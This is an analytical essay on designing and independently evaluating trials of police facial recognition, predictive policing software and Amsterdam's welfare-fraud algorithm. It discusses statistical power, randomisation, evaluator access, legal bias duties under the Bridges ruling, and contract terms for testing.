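The Cambridge researchers who tested Essex Police's software also studied whether deployments affected crime. Their report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, combines three studies conducted between January and June 2025, according to Biometric Update. Big Brother Watch, which opposes the technology, says the researchers found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments.

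That summary gives no estimate or confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether the study ruled out any useful reduction or was too small to detect one. The formula for testing the effect of publicity on daily alerts also works for daily crimes. In a town centre with four crimes a day, a study would need about 370 days with cameras and 370 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall. Essex Police made only 77 deployments before pausing in August 2025. With 77 days of each kind, a study could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 21%. Even with unlimited days without cameras for comparison, the fall would need to be at least about 15%.

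The Essex study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, and in Croydon a fall in crime with other causes could be mistaken for an effect of the cameras. The Essex result is still evidence against a dramatic effect, if the study measured crime close to the cameras and soon after they were removed.

### Why the number of districts matters

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a randomised experiment with crime-prediction software (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, RAND, 2014). They matched six districts in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to use the software. Officers in those three districts received maps of blocks where the model predicted property crime, and patrolled those blocks on overtime. The other three districts also had overtime patrols, but sent them to places where property crimes had recently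 clustered.

The evaluators found no significant difference in property crime. The National Institute of Justice, the US government agency that funded the work, lists several possible reasons: the police did not carry out the plan properly, the trial had low statistical power, and the theory behind the programme had problems. The software's maps may also have given officers little information beyond what was in the ordinary hotspot maps.

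The trial lacked statistical power because three coin tosses can assign three pairs of districts in only eight ways. If the software made no difference, the software district would still do better in every pair one time in eight by chance. A test based only on the random assignment therefore could not have reached the usual 5% significance level, however many crimes the police recorded.

Monthly figures give analysts more data, but seven months of totals from six districts are not 42 independent tests. A factory closure or a new commander's changes to patrols may affect a district's totals for months. The number of districts therefore still limits what the trial can show, just as the number of volunteers limits a seeded test in which each person walks past ten times.

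Suppose half the districts in a trial get the software, and local events make each district's crime rise or fall from one period to the next with a standard deviation of 10%.

| Districts in each group | Smallest fall the trial has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 30% |
| 10 | About 13% |
| 50 | About 6% |

Counting more crimes in the same six districts would barely change the first row, because the uncertainty comes from local events. Organisers can reduce that uncertainty somewhat by matching districts closely and adjusting for past crime, but recruiting more districts usually works better.

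Washington, DC, had far more units in its trial of body-worn cameras because it randomised officers instead of districts. The city assigned 2,224 officers either to wear cameras or not, and published its analysis plan beforehand (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019). The estimated effects on use of force and complaints from the public were very small and not statistically significant. This result is much more informative than the null result from six districts in Shreveport because the trial included so many officers. However, officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, which could have reduced the difference between the groups.

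Organisers need to randomise units small enough to provide many comparisons but large enough to contain most of the system's effects. Randomising officers would not work for a camera van, for example, because the van affects everyone on the street.

### Randomising days in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues used days. Their software treated crime a little like earthquakes, with each offence temporarily raising the risk of another nearby. For a square *n*, the expected rate of crime at time *t* was:

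λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's long-term background rate, and the sum covers earlier crimes at times *t*ᵢ. Each crime triggers an average of θ further crimes, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. Every morning the software updated its estimates from the previous 365 days of records and ranked the squares.

The experiment covered three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a human analyst separately chose 20 squares, 150 metres across, for every 12-hour shift. After both had chosen, a random number generator decided whose map the patrols would receive. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew that they came from two sources. Officers had to spend their spare time on shift in the squares and deal with whatever they saw there.

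The researchers discarded days when the analyst was absent, which left 510 days, 249 with the software's maps and 261 with the analyst's. The same officers worked in the same neighbourhoods under both conditions, so the comparison avoided the differences between districts that had weakened the Shreveport trial. The researchers also counted crime across each whole division, so their figures would still include crimes that moved a few streets away.

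Patrols using the software reduced crime by an estimated average of 7.4%. The estimated reduction for patrols using the analyst's maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

The 7.4% comes from the relationship between crime and the time officers spent in the squares, not simply from comparing software days with analyst days. The trial randomized which map officers received, but not how long they patrolled the squares. Officers had more spare time on quiet days, so low crime could have led to more patrolling, as well as patrolling leading to less crime. That problem should also affect the analyst's days, so the contrast between the two maps is more persuasive than the 7.4% alone. But a significant result for one map and a non-significant result for the other do not by themselves show that the maps had different effects.

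Another weakness of randomising days is that a patrol's effect can outlast the day. If a patrol on Monday deters burglars until Thursday, it also lowers crime on days that the trial may have assigned to the other map, so the difference between the maps' effects looks smaller than it is. Mohler and colleagues accepted that their days might not be independent so that they could compare the maps in the same places and with the same officers.

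Kent Police, in England, took part in a test of prediction accuracy that people sometimes mistake for a second trial of crime reduction, although the 7.4% came only from Los Angeles. In Kent, the software and an analyst made predictions for two areas for 58 days in early 2013, but patrols received neither map. This silent test avoided the problem of patrols preventing the crimes that the maps predicted. Across the tests in Kent and Los Angeles, the software's squares captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' squares.

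Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, the company that sold software based on this method. Two others worked for the police forces involved. Random assignment and identical maps made it harder for these interests to influence what happened on the street. These safeguards gave less protection against favourable choices in the analysis, such as focusing on the relationship with patrol time instead of comparing days directly.

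### How small squares defeated a large trial

Philadelphia's experiment was bigger than Shreveport's and tested more ways of responding to predictions. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 of the city's 22 police districts to four conditions, five to each. It left out the airport and the district with the least crime of the type it studied.

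- In the control districts, officers worked as usual and had no access to the software.
- In the awareness districts, officers learned about the predicted squares at the start of their shift and went there when they could.
- In the marked-car districts, officers got the same information, and one marked police car patrolled only those squares.
- In the unmarked-car districts, plain-clothes officers did the same job in an unmarked car.

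The patrols ran for eight hours a day in two three-month phases, one aimed at property crime and the other at violence. In the property phase, the squares in the marked-car districts had 31% less crime than expected. In the eight hours after the patrols ended, crime was 40% lower than expected, so offenders did not seem to be waiting for the car to leave. The other responses produced no meaningful reduction, and some of the results for violence showed an increase.

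The 31% reduction was not statistically significant. Taylor and Ratcliffe's *Was the pope to blame?* describes the experiment as having worked "practically, but not statistically". The squares were only 500 feet across, with three per district on each shift, and hardly any crimes happened in them.

Five districts with three squares each provide about 1,350 square-shifts in 90 days. If each square had a 2% chance of a property crime during a shift, the control group would have about 27 crimes, and a 31% reduction would leave about 19. The difference of eight crimes is only slightly larger than its standard error of about seven, so the trial would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting it. To raise that chance to 80%, the police would need about five times as much data, either from 15 months of patrols or from 25 districts per condition. Philadelphia has only 22 districts in total.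 Allowing for differences between districts would further increase the amount of data needed.

Taylor and Ratcliffe used thought experiments to test four alternative designs. Only the design with larger squares, and therefore more crimes in each, reached acceptable statistical power. Adding more sites, as other researchers had suggested, helped less than they had hoped. Low power was not limited to places with little crime, since Philadelphia had more property crime per resident than Chicago or Los Angeles.

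Larger squares have drawbacks. In the invented example, making each square three times as wide might raise the expected number of crimes from 27 to 162, which would make a 31% fall fairly easy to detect. But one car would have to cover nine times the area, and if its effect shrank to a 10% fall, the trial would probably miss it. Taylor and Ratcliffe also warn that larger squares put more residents under police scrutiny, so organisers would need to measure the effects of that scrutiny too.

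In the 2020 paper, the researchers thought the reductions were probably too small to affect crime across a district or the city. Taylor and Ratcliffe later used a graphical analysis to argue that the marked cars probably did reduce property crime across their districts. Because that analysis came after the main results, it is a reason to test the idea again, but it is weaker evidence than a planned measurement would be.

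### Testing the software and the response

Predictions can reduce crime only if somebody acts on them, so a trial of crime-prediction software tests the software and the response together. The Philadelphia design helped separate the two. Comparing the awareness districts with the control districts showed the effect of the information without extra resources. Comparing the marked-car districts with the awareness districts showed what a dedicated car added, and comparing marked with unmarked cars showed whether visibility mattered.

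The design could not show whether the software chose better squares than a person would have. No district sent a dedicated marked car to squares chosen by an analyst, so the 31% could have come mainly from the car. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledged this and said they were mainly studying how police should respond to predictions. They had also restricted the software in two ways that made it less accurate, which is another reason not to judge the product by this result.

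A strength of the Los Angeles trial was that officers had the same instructions under both maps. The Shreveport police also tried to keep the response consistent by giving overtime patrols to all six districts, but two commands used the software's maps in different ways, and the evaluators reported difficulty coordinating a single approach. Staff also spent a lot of time making the maps by hand, and the department struggled to recruit officers for the overtime. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the software would have worked with a consistent response.

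| Trial | What chance decided | What differed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Which district in each of three pairs | Predicted blocks or recent hotspots | No significant difference |
| Los Angeles | Which map on each of 510 days | Software's squares or an analyst's | Estimated 7.4% reduction with the software's maps |
| Philadelphia | Which of four conditions in 20 districts | The police response to predictions | 31% less property crime than expected with marked cars, but not statistically significant |

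Trials of live facial recognition also need to separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers deployed with them. Comparing a street that has cameras and ten extra officers with one that has neither measures only their combined effect. That may be useful to a police force deciding whether to run such operations at all. But a force deciding whether to spend money on cameras or officers needs a third street in the comparison, with ten extra officers and no cameras.

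### A randomised trial of live facial recognition

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of live facial recognition, but the crime-prediction experiments suggest how to run one. The following design uses one camera van for a year and pairs of similar town centres. Its numbers are invented.

| Item | Design |
|---|---|
| Sites | 24 town centres in 12 pairs, matched on past crime, crime trends and the number of pedestrians |
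| Assignment | On each trial day, ten officers go to both centres in a pair. A coin toss decides which one also gets the cameras |
| Main measure | Thefts, robberies and assaults reported by the public within 300 metres, on that day and the next |
| Displacement | The same crimes between 300 and 800 metres away, and within 300 metres over the following week |
| Ordinary policing | The force lists twice as many suitable days as it needs and draws the trial days at random. The other days show crime without cameras or extra officers |
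| Size | 25 trial days per pair, 300 in total |

Both centres in a pair are in the trial on the same day, so rain, school holidays and citywide trends affect them about equally. If each has an average of ten relevant crimes over the two days, detecting a 10% reduction would take about 150 trial days if the counts varied only by chance. Crime also varies for other reasons, so the design doubles that to 300 days. The main measure counts crimes reported by the public because extra officers may record more of the offences they see themselves.

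Displacement is harder to measure. Suppose the cameras prevent one crime near the van, but the offender commits it 500 metres away instead. If the surrounding ring normally has 20 crimes in two days, the count rises to 21. Detecting that increase would take about 320 trial days if crime counts vary only by chance, which is optimistic, and about 640 with the same doubling. This trial could therefore miss even complete displacement. The organisers should publish the estimate for the ring with its confidence interval, and not report a non-significant result as proof that crime did not move. Several police forces could use the same distances and combine their data.

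Mohler and colleagues cite research in which hotspot policing moved only some of the crime and reduced the total. If thefts near the cameras fell by 12 and thefts in the ring rose by five, the net reduction would be seven. Thefts in the ring could also fall, in which case counting only the area near the cameras would understate the benefit.

The daily design is good at detecting short-term effects but would miss much of an effect that lasts for months. If a visit frightens thieves away until the van returns, crime will also be low on the comparison days. Randomly choosing which places get the vans would measure a lasting effect better. The national rollout of 40 extra vans could allow this, since Statewatch reports that nobody yet knew which forces would receive them or when. If the vans cannot reach every town at once, the order could be random, and the towns still waiting would be the comparison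 group.

The lottery should be among town centres rather than whole police forces, because one van is unlikely to have a visible effect on crime across a county and there are too few forces for a precise comparison. A trial with 120 town centres, half of them waiting to receive the system, could detect a fall in crime of about 8% if local events typically moved crime by 15%.

A different lottery could test whether being on the watchlist makes arrest more likely. The police could take a group of people wanted for less serious offences, put a random half on the watchlist immediately and add the others after eight weeks. Officers would keep looking for everyone by the usual methods. If 46% of the first half and 40% of the second were in custody after eight weeks, the difference would be the effect of being on the list. Detecting a difference of that size would require about 1,065 people in each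 half. The trial would have to exclude missing people and people wanted for violence or sexual offences, because delaying their addition to the list would be unacceptable.

### Cost, ethics and operational need

The main extra burden of the paired design is staffing the sites without cameras. Ten officers working six hours a day for 300 days would work 18,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 11 people. That is a lot for one force, but the officers would still be patrolling busy town centres. The police could drop this group and compare cameras with ordinary policing, as long as they said they were testing the cameras and officers together.

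One ethical objection to random assignment is that it would deny some towns a system that might prevent robberies. This would be a strong argument if good evidence already showed that the system prevented robberies. At present, most town centres have no cameras on most days because there are too few vans, and choosing the vans' locations at random need not reduce the number of deployments. Residents might still object to being scanned for research, and random assignment does not answer that objection. Each site would need its own legal justification before it could enter the draw.

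Police commanders may also object that they need to send the van where the danger is greatest. They often know things that a coin toss can't account for, such as a threat against a particular event. The protocol can let them reserve some days for urgent operations and leave those days out of the trial, but they must reserve them before they know the result of the toss. Otherwise they could send the van to the sites where they expect the best results. The objection is weaker for routine deployments. Police in Los Angeles chose their patrol maps at random for 510 days, and Philadelphia randomised almost every district in the city.

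Some supporters would reply that finding people wanted for rape or kidnap is worthwhile even if the crime rate never changes. That is reasonable, and a police force that agrees can make arrests the main outcome of its trial. It would then need to compare those arrests with the number the same officers could make without cameras, and it should not use a fall in local crime as its headline result.

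## Who should evaluate a trial, and what must they be able to see?

In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police ran the pilot, counted the arrests, chose the comparison and announced the results. The force may have done all of this fairly, but outsiders can't check. An independent evaluator is meant to address this, but almost any evaluator can be called independent, so the terms of the evaluator's work are better evidence of independence than the label.

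### The parts of independence

A reader can usually answer the five main questions about a trial's evaluator from a contract, a funding statement or a list of authors.

- Who pays? An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client. A fixed fee, payable whatever the findings, reduces the pressure.
- Who chooses the questions? If a police force asks only about false alerts, an honest evaluator may give it an excellent report on a system that misses half of the people it is looking for.
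- Who holds the data? An evaluator who receives a spreadsheet of "correct alerts" can add them up but cannot tell whether they were correct.
- Who may publish? Suppose ten forces try a useless system, and arrests happen to rise in five places and fall in the other five. If forces publish only good results, the public will see five successes and no failures.
- Who gains from the result? Suppliers gain money, and senior officers may gain promotion. Campaigners can also have a stake, since a bad result helps their cause.

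The table applies these questions to five evaluations.

| Evaluation | Who paid or commissioned | Who chose the questions | Who held the data | Publication | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Essex, London | A public research council | The researchers | The force, though the researchers made their own observations | The researchers decided, after the force saw a draft | No commercial stake, but both authors work on human rights |
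| Cardiff University, South Wales | The trial's budget, mostly Home Office money | The evaluators, around the force's aims | Mainly the force | Report made public | The evaluators' institute, which had a long partnership with the force |
| National Physical Laboratory, 2022 | The two forces using the software | The laboratory and the forces | The laboratory, using police video and custody images | Full report made public | The forces, and perhaps a laboratory hoping for more work |
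| RAND, Shreveport | The National Institute of Justice | The funder's research programme and RAND | The police, though RAND also did interviews | Report made public, with no significant effect on crime | RAND had no product to sell |
| Supplier's check of its own update, Essex | The company | The company | The company | The company decides | The company |

Fussey and Murray report that the Home Office made an independent evaluation a condition of its funding for South Wales. The force still had to work with its evaluators, but it could not take the money without being evaluated. Other funders could easily set the same condition.

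No evaluator in the table is independent in every respect, and who paid for a study is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. The Metropolitan Police describe the laboratory's 2022 study as commissioned, yet it had better evidence on matching than the Essex researchers did because it used logged volunteers. The Essex researchers, who took no police money, had to rely on officers' identity checks, but they had better evidence on what officers did.

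Freedom to publish and access to the data probably matter most. If an evaluator asks a narrow question but releases the raw counts, somebody else can use them to answer a better one. A good study is of little use if it is never published. Even regulators may not be told about problems, as happened with a different police system, which searches recorded images against the Police National Database. The data protection regulator's deputy commissioner said the office had learned of bias in the algorithm only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)).

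Developers should still test their own software, because they know its faults best and can fix them. But a buyer should treat the results as claims to check. Fussey and Murray noted in 2019 that developers had begun to advertise uniform performance across populations, often with no visible independent verification. In the Los Angeles crime-prediction study, two authors had a financial stake in the method, but the results are easier to trust than such claims because the patrols' maps were randomly assigned.

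### What Fussey and Murray could see

The Essex researchers had unusually good access to the London trials. They joined after the fourth deployment and followed the remaining six from beginning to end, between June 2018 and February 2019. They attended the briefing before each deployment and the debriefing afterwards, usually the next day, and the force invited them to several planning meetings.

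During deployments, they mainly watched the control room, where officers monitored the camera feeds, argued about matches and sent instructions to colleagues outside. They also spoke to the teams making the stops, plain-clothes officers, the uniformed officers handing out information and the staff doing the technical evaluation. Because the deployments were spread over more than seven months, they could go back to people with further questions. The force never refused their requests to speak to someone.

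They read every document the force gave them, including its legal mandate and impact assessments. Outside the force, they interviewed regulators, technical experts and two civil liberties groups, Liberty and Big Brother Watch, whose staff had been on the street at almost every deployment. Both groups had a stake too, because they were involved in legal challenges to the technology, but their staff saw encounters that nobody in the control room could see.

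This access let Fussey and Murray see how officers decided whether to stop someone, which neither the force's totals nor an alert log recording only "person stopped" would have shown. Sometimes control room staff radioed out a person's description while they were still discussing the match, and each time, officers then tried to stop the person. At the second Romford deployment, officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices and made the decisive choice to intervene at least five times. They frequently overruled control room staff who decided against a stop, but never those who decided in favour of one. Fussey and Murray called this a "presumption to intervene".

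### What they could not see

The researchers arrived too late to study the decision to hold the trials. They found no document explaining why the force had chosen live operations over a simulation. They also did not observe the April 2019 trial that used only volunteers.

The evaluators examined all the documents the force provided but had no power to demand others, so they relied on the force to disclose anything awkward. The force seems to have been open with them, and they praised its staff for this, but a less cooperative force could have shown evaluators much less under the same formal terms.

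Fussey did all the observing, while Murray led the legal analysis. Fussey could not watch the control room and the street at the same time, so some of the evidence about stops had to come from officers and campaigners. A second observer would have improved the evidence at little cost. The researchers also left the software's technical performance to the police review and did not assess compliance with data protection law, in which they were not experts.

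### The right of reply

The force received a draft before publication so that it could correct factual errors and reply to the findings. It chose not to reply, then publicly disputed the report's tone and error rate after publication.

The researchers had already compared notes with the police's own technical reviewers so that both would use the same statistics. As a result, the two sides disagreed about what to divide the number of false alerts by, but hardly at all about the number itself, and readers could calculate the rates themselves.

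Other trials could use a similar arrangement with firmer rules. The organisers might get 15 working days to identify factual errors, with evidence for each. The evaluator would decide which corrections to accept and publish the organisers' full reply with the report. This would let the organisers point out an outsider's mistakes without giving them a veto over the text.

### What the *Bridges* judgment requires

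Access to the London trials depended on the force's goodwill. But British public bodies have a legal duty to do one part of an evaluation, which is to find out whether software treats people differently by race or sex.

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by Liberty, challenged South Wales Police over two deployments. The High Court rejected the claim in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the force on several grounds. One was that the force had breached the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination in their work.

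The force breached the duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The judges did not find that the software was biased, but the duty concerns the process a public body follows, so the force could breach it without anyone proving unequal results.

The force had three main answers, and the court accepted none of them as sufficient.

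The supplier, NEC, cited commercial secrecy and would not disclose details of the faces on which it had trained the software, so Bridges's expert could not assess whether the training data were balanced. The judges thought the company's position might be understandable, but a public body cannot delegate its equality duty, and a supplier's secrecy does not excuse the body from meeting it.

The force also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people make mistakes too, and that the check did not address the force's duty to investigate the software.

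Finally, a police witness had looked at the sex and ethnicity of people who triggered alerts. But the force had deleted the data on everybody else almost immediately, which protected their privacy but left no record of the crowd's sex and ethnicity. A test for bias needs that record. If 80% of false alerts are for men, the software may be biased, or 80% of the crowd may be men, as might happen outside a rugby match.

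People can still disagree about how much testing is enough, because the judgment requires reasonable steps rather than proof that every group has the same error rate. A force that runs a careful seeded test with too few people to establish whether error rates differ between groups has probably done much more than South Wales Police had. Relying on a test of another company's product, as Essex Police did at first, looks considerably weaker.

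### What to put in the contract

A public body has the most power over a supplier before signing the contract. If the contract does not cover testing, the body may discover during a trial that it needs the supplier's permission to do something it is legally expected to do. The judgment does not prescribe contract terms, but it gives buyers good reason to require the following.

- The supplier discloses its own results by age, sex and ethnicity, with the software version, threshold and numbers of people tested.
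- The buyer and its evaluator may test the software on people of their choosing and publish the results without the supplier's approval.
- The supplier announces every update in advance, and keeps the old version available so that evaluators can run both on the same video.
- The system exports its full logs in a format that an evaluator can read without the supplier's help.
- If the supplier refuses any of this, the buyer can end the contract without paying a penalty.

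The contract should include a separate clause on the right to publish results. Some database companies have long used licences that forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission, and a police force could easily agree to similar terms without noticing.

These clauses need not expose trade secrets. The 2022 laboratory test measured hits, misses and false alerts without inspecting the source code or training data. A public body can likewise learn whether a system fails by sending known people past the cameras, and a supplier can't refuse that test on the grounds that it would reveal its code. Evaluators who want to know why the system fails may need to look inside it, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

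### The missing Croydon evaluation

The Metropolitan Police published headline results from Croydon in May 2026, including the one false alert and the fall in crime, but not the full evaluation. Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that when its campaigners requested the evaluation under freedom of information law, the force replied that its annual report, due "around October 2026", would include information on the project.

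The force did not wait to plan an expansion. In June, it was preparing to announce fixed cameras across the West End and Soho, after what Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) called a successful pilot and a court ruling in the force's favour. The ruling concerned a later human rights challenge to the force's policy, not whether the Croydon cameras had reduced crime. By late October, newspapers were reporting plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter about surveillance.

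The annual report seems not to have appeared on time. On 19 November, the Metropolitan Police web page on facial recognition still listed only the 2025 edition. The Croydon evaluation was not on the page, eight months after the pilot ended. The page may be out of date, since it also said new policy documents were expected by March 2026.

The force may have read a thorough internal evaluation before deciding to expand. If so, publishing it would answer much of the criticism. Until then, outsiders cannot check the figures behind the headlines.

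An annual report might not fill the gap anyway. The previous one, published on 31 October 2025, covered a year of arrests, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls (Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025)). It was more candid than a press release, because it also gave the ethnicity of the people wrongly flagged. But a force's yearly account of its own activity is not an independent evaluation of one pilot.

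When an official account is missing or incomplete, other people write their own. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, tracked the police force's use of the cameras with help from a Croydon councillor. She also asked readers to tell the government that they did not want the technology on their streets. Both Garbett and the force have a stake in the issue, and Londoners currently have to choose between their accounts or read both sceptically.

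The force now has a chance to do better in its trial of handheld devices that let officers identify someone from a photograph. According to its web page, the force will consider wider use after a six-month proof of concept with a small number of trained users. The page mentions no outside evaluator.

### Auditing from outside

Evaluators can learn something without any access. *A Sociotechnical Audit*, published in 2022 by Evani Radiya-Dixit of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge, assessed three British police uses of facial recognition: the live systems in London and South Wales, and a phone app that South Wales officers used to identify people. Radiya-Dixit turned legal requirements and ethical guidance into questions about matters such as discrimination, accuracy, human decisions and oversight, and answered them mainly from public documents.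 All three uses failed to meet the audit's minimum standards, and the report called for a ban on police use of facial recognition in public places.

No police force can block this method or negotiate its conclusions, and anyone can apply the same questions to another force or repeat the audit to see whether anything has changed. A force that thinks an answer is wrong can publish the missing document.

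However, an outside auditor can mistake unpublished work for work that was never done. If a force has tested its software for bias but kept the results private, an auditor who sees only public documents may mark it down as if it had done no testing. The low mark may be a fair judgement of the force's openness, but it isn't evidence about the software. The audit also could not establish whether operators had rejected correct matches, or how many wanted people the cameras had missed. Its call for a ban rests largely on judgements about rights and safeguards, which better performance figures would not necessarily change.

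Outsiders can sometimes test a product if it is on open sale. Fussey and Murray describe a dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software, in which researchers found that tools for classifying people's gender worked worst on darker-skinned women. Amazon objected that classifying gender is a different task from recognising a face. The researcher Joy Buolamwini published a detailed rebuttal, but a system's owner can easily raise such objections when an evaluator cannot test the installed system in its usual settings.

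### What the evaluator needs to see

For live facial recognition, an evaluator needs access to six things, some of them very quickly.

| Access | What the evaluator can find out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Raw alert logs, with the time, camera, similarity score and outcome of each alert | Whether the published totals are right, and how many alerts were never resolved | After each deployment |
| Dismissed alerts, with both images | Whether operators rejected correct matches | Before the force deletes the footage, normally within 31 days |
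| Threshold and version history | Whether all the results come from the same system | Throughout, including failed updates |
| Watchlist composition: numbers by reason for listing, sex, ethnicity, and age and source of photograph | Whom the force was looking for, and whether entries were out of date | The same day, because the force deletes the list within 24 hours |
| Officer deployment records, including arrests that did not start with an alert | What each arrest cost in staff time, and which arrests the cameras led to | After each deployment |
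| The right to run seeded tests | How many people the system misses | On ordinary days, and again after any important change |

The evaluator should choose the dates of the seeded tests and tell as few staff as possible. If operators know that volunteers are coming on Tuesday, they may spend Monday adjusting the cameras.

Some of these records may not exist unless somebody asks for them in advance. Essex Police, for example, do not routinely record the ethnic make-up of their watchlists. The protocol should therefore list the records the evaluator needs, and the evaluator should test that list on one practice deployment. Missing fields are easy to add at that stage, but data that was never recorded cannot be recovered months later.

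Evaluators need access only to records that help them assess the system. In a trial of software that ranks welfare claims, they would need the scores, the rejected claims and a random sample of claims the software never flagged, but no record of camera settings.

### Security, privacy and cost

The police have good reasons to keep some of this material private. A suspect could learn from a published watchlist that detectives have identified them, and a detailed staffing record could show where patrols are thin. But the police can show this material to an evaluator without making it public.

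A secure data room makes this possible. The force puts the records on a computer system that researchers can use but not copy from. Researchers who pass background checks analyse the records there, and can take away only their results, after someone has checked that these identify nobody. The UK's Office for National Statistics already gives approved researchers access to sensitive records in this way. In a trial, the person checking the results should either not work for the force or have power only to remove identifying details. Otherwise the force could use the check to censor bad news.

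Delaying publication deals with many of the remaining security problems. The location of a deployment may be secret beforehand, but there is little left to hide after a marked van has stood there all day. The force could release most details after three months. If it needs to withhold the details of a deployment for longer, it could say so publicly, with a reason and a date for reviewing the decision. Readers would then at least know, for example, that they were seeing 22 of 24 deployments.

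Privacy is harder, because the people in the footage did not agree to help researchers. Evaluators can reduce the intrusion by viewing images on police premises and recording only a code, a score and a judgement. If they sample the footage to estimate the makeup of the crowd, they can keep only the totals. Those estimates will contain errors, but they would supply some of the information whose absence troubled the court in *Bridges*.

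Protecting privacy can also hide the most important result. Statisticians often withhold small counts so that readers can't work out who was counted. A rule against publishing numbers below ten would have concealed the finding, reported by the BBC, that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were black. The police sensibly published the figure for the whole city over a full year, which made it very hard to identify anybody.

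Evaluation adds a modest amount to the cost of a trial. Suppose an evaluator charges £800 a day, observes 24 deployments and spends another 60 days on analysis. That comes to about £67,000. Adding 100 volunteers for a one-day seeded test, at £150 each, brings the total to about £82,000 before equipment. The rail police's trial in London reportedly cost £320,000, so this evaluation would add about a quarter to the cost of a similar trial. Smaller forces could share an evaluator and use the same forms. For a two-day trial of handheld cameras, one outside observer and a published log might be enough.

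### Who could insist on access?

Regulators with the right powers could demand these records, but in London their role was less clear than the public might have thought. The Metropolitan Police told people that three agencies monitored and regulated its use of facial recognition. One was the Biometrics Commissioner, whose office told Fussey and Murray that doing so was outside its legal remit. Another was the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who had sat on a biometrics board but said he had never been entirely clear about the range and scope of the pilots.

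The data protection regulator has since audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Such audits can improve how forces handle data and check for bias, but it is easy to read too much into them. After the audit in South Wales and Gwent, a chief superintendent told Computer Weekly that independent scrutiny left the forces better able to show that their use of the technology was fair and proportionate. The audit supports part of that claim, but like the one in Essex, it assessed compliance with data protection law.

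The Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) that the government plans to create an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan two weeks later. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he argued that oversight must include powers of audit, inspection and compliance, and asked whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. He also asked who would determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of each use of the technology, which the government's response had left open. If the law gives the watchdog a right to see alert logs and run seeded tests, future evaluators will depend much less on whether a police force is willing to give them access.

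## How have trials in welfare, shops, transport and medicine been designed?

Amsterdam gave outsiders much of the access that evaluators of police trials often lack. When journalists asked about an algorithm the city was developing to screen welfare applications, the city released the code and later ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data. The city had abandoned the algorithm by the time the journalists published, but anyone can study what went wrong.

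### Amsterdam: the bias that changed direction

The algorithm, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, to give each application a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people at home. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city aimed to investigate fewer people, reject more of those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers.

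The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the ones it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. To measure fairness, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens.

A different measure would have suggested that this first model was biased against Dutch applicants instead. According to Lighthouse's figures, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants. If one group's applications need investigating more often, closing one of these gaps usually widens the other, so the city had to choose which gap to reduce.

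The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged people with Western and non-Western nationalities about equally often.

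The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, with about the same success rate. Lighthouse suggests the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the new bias.

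The 22% figure is uncertain. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or 12.2% of the women. That difference is only 1.4 times its standard error. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

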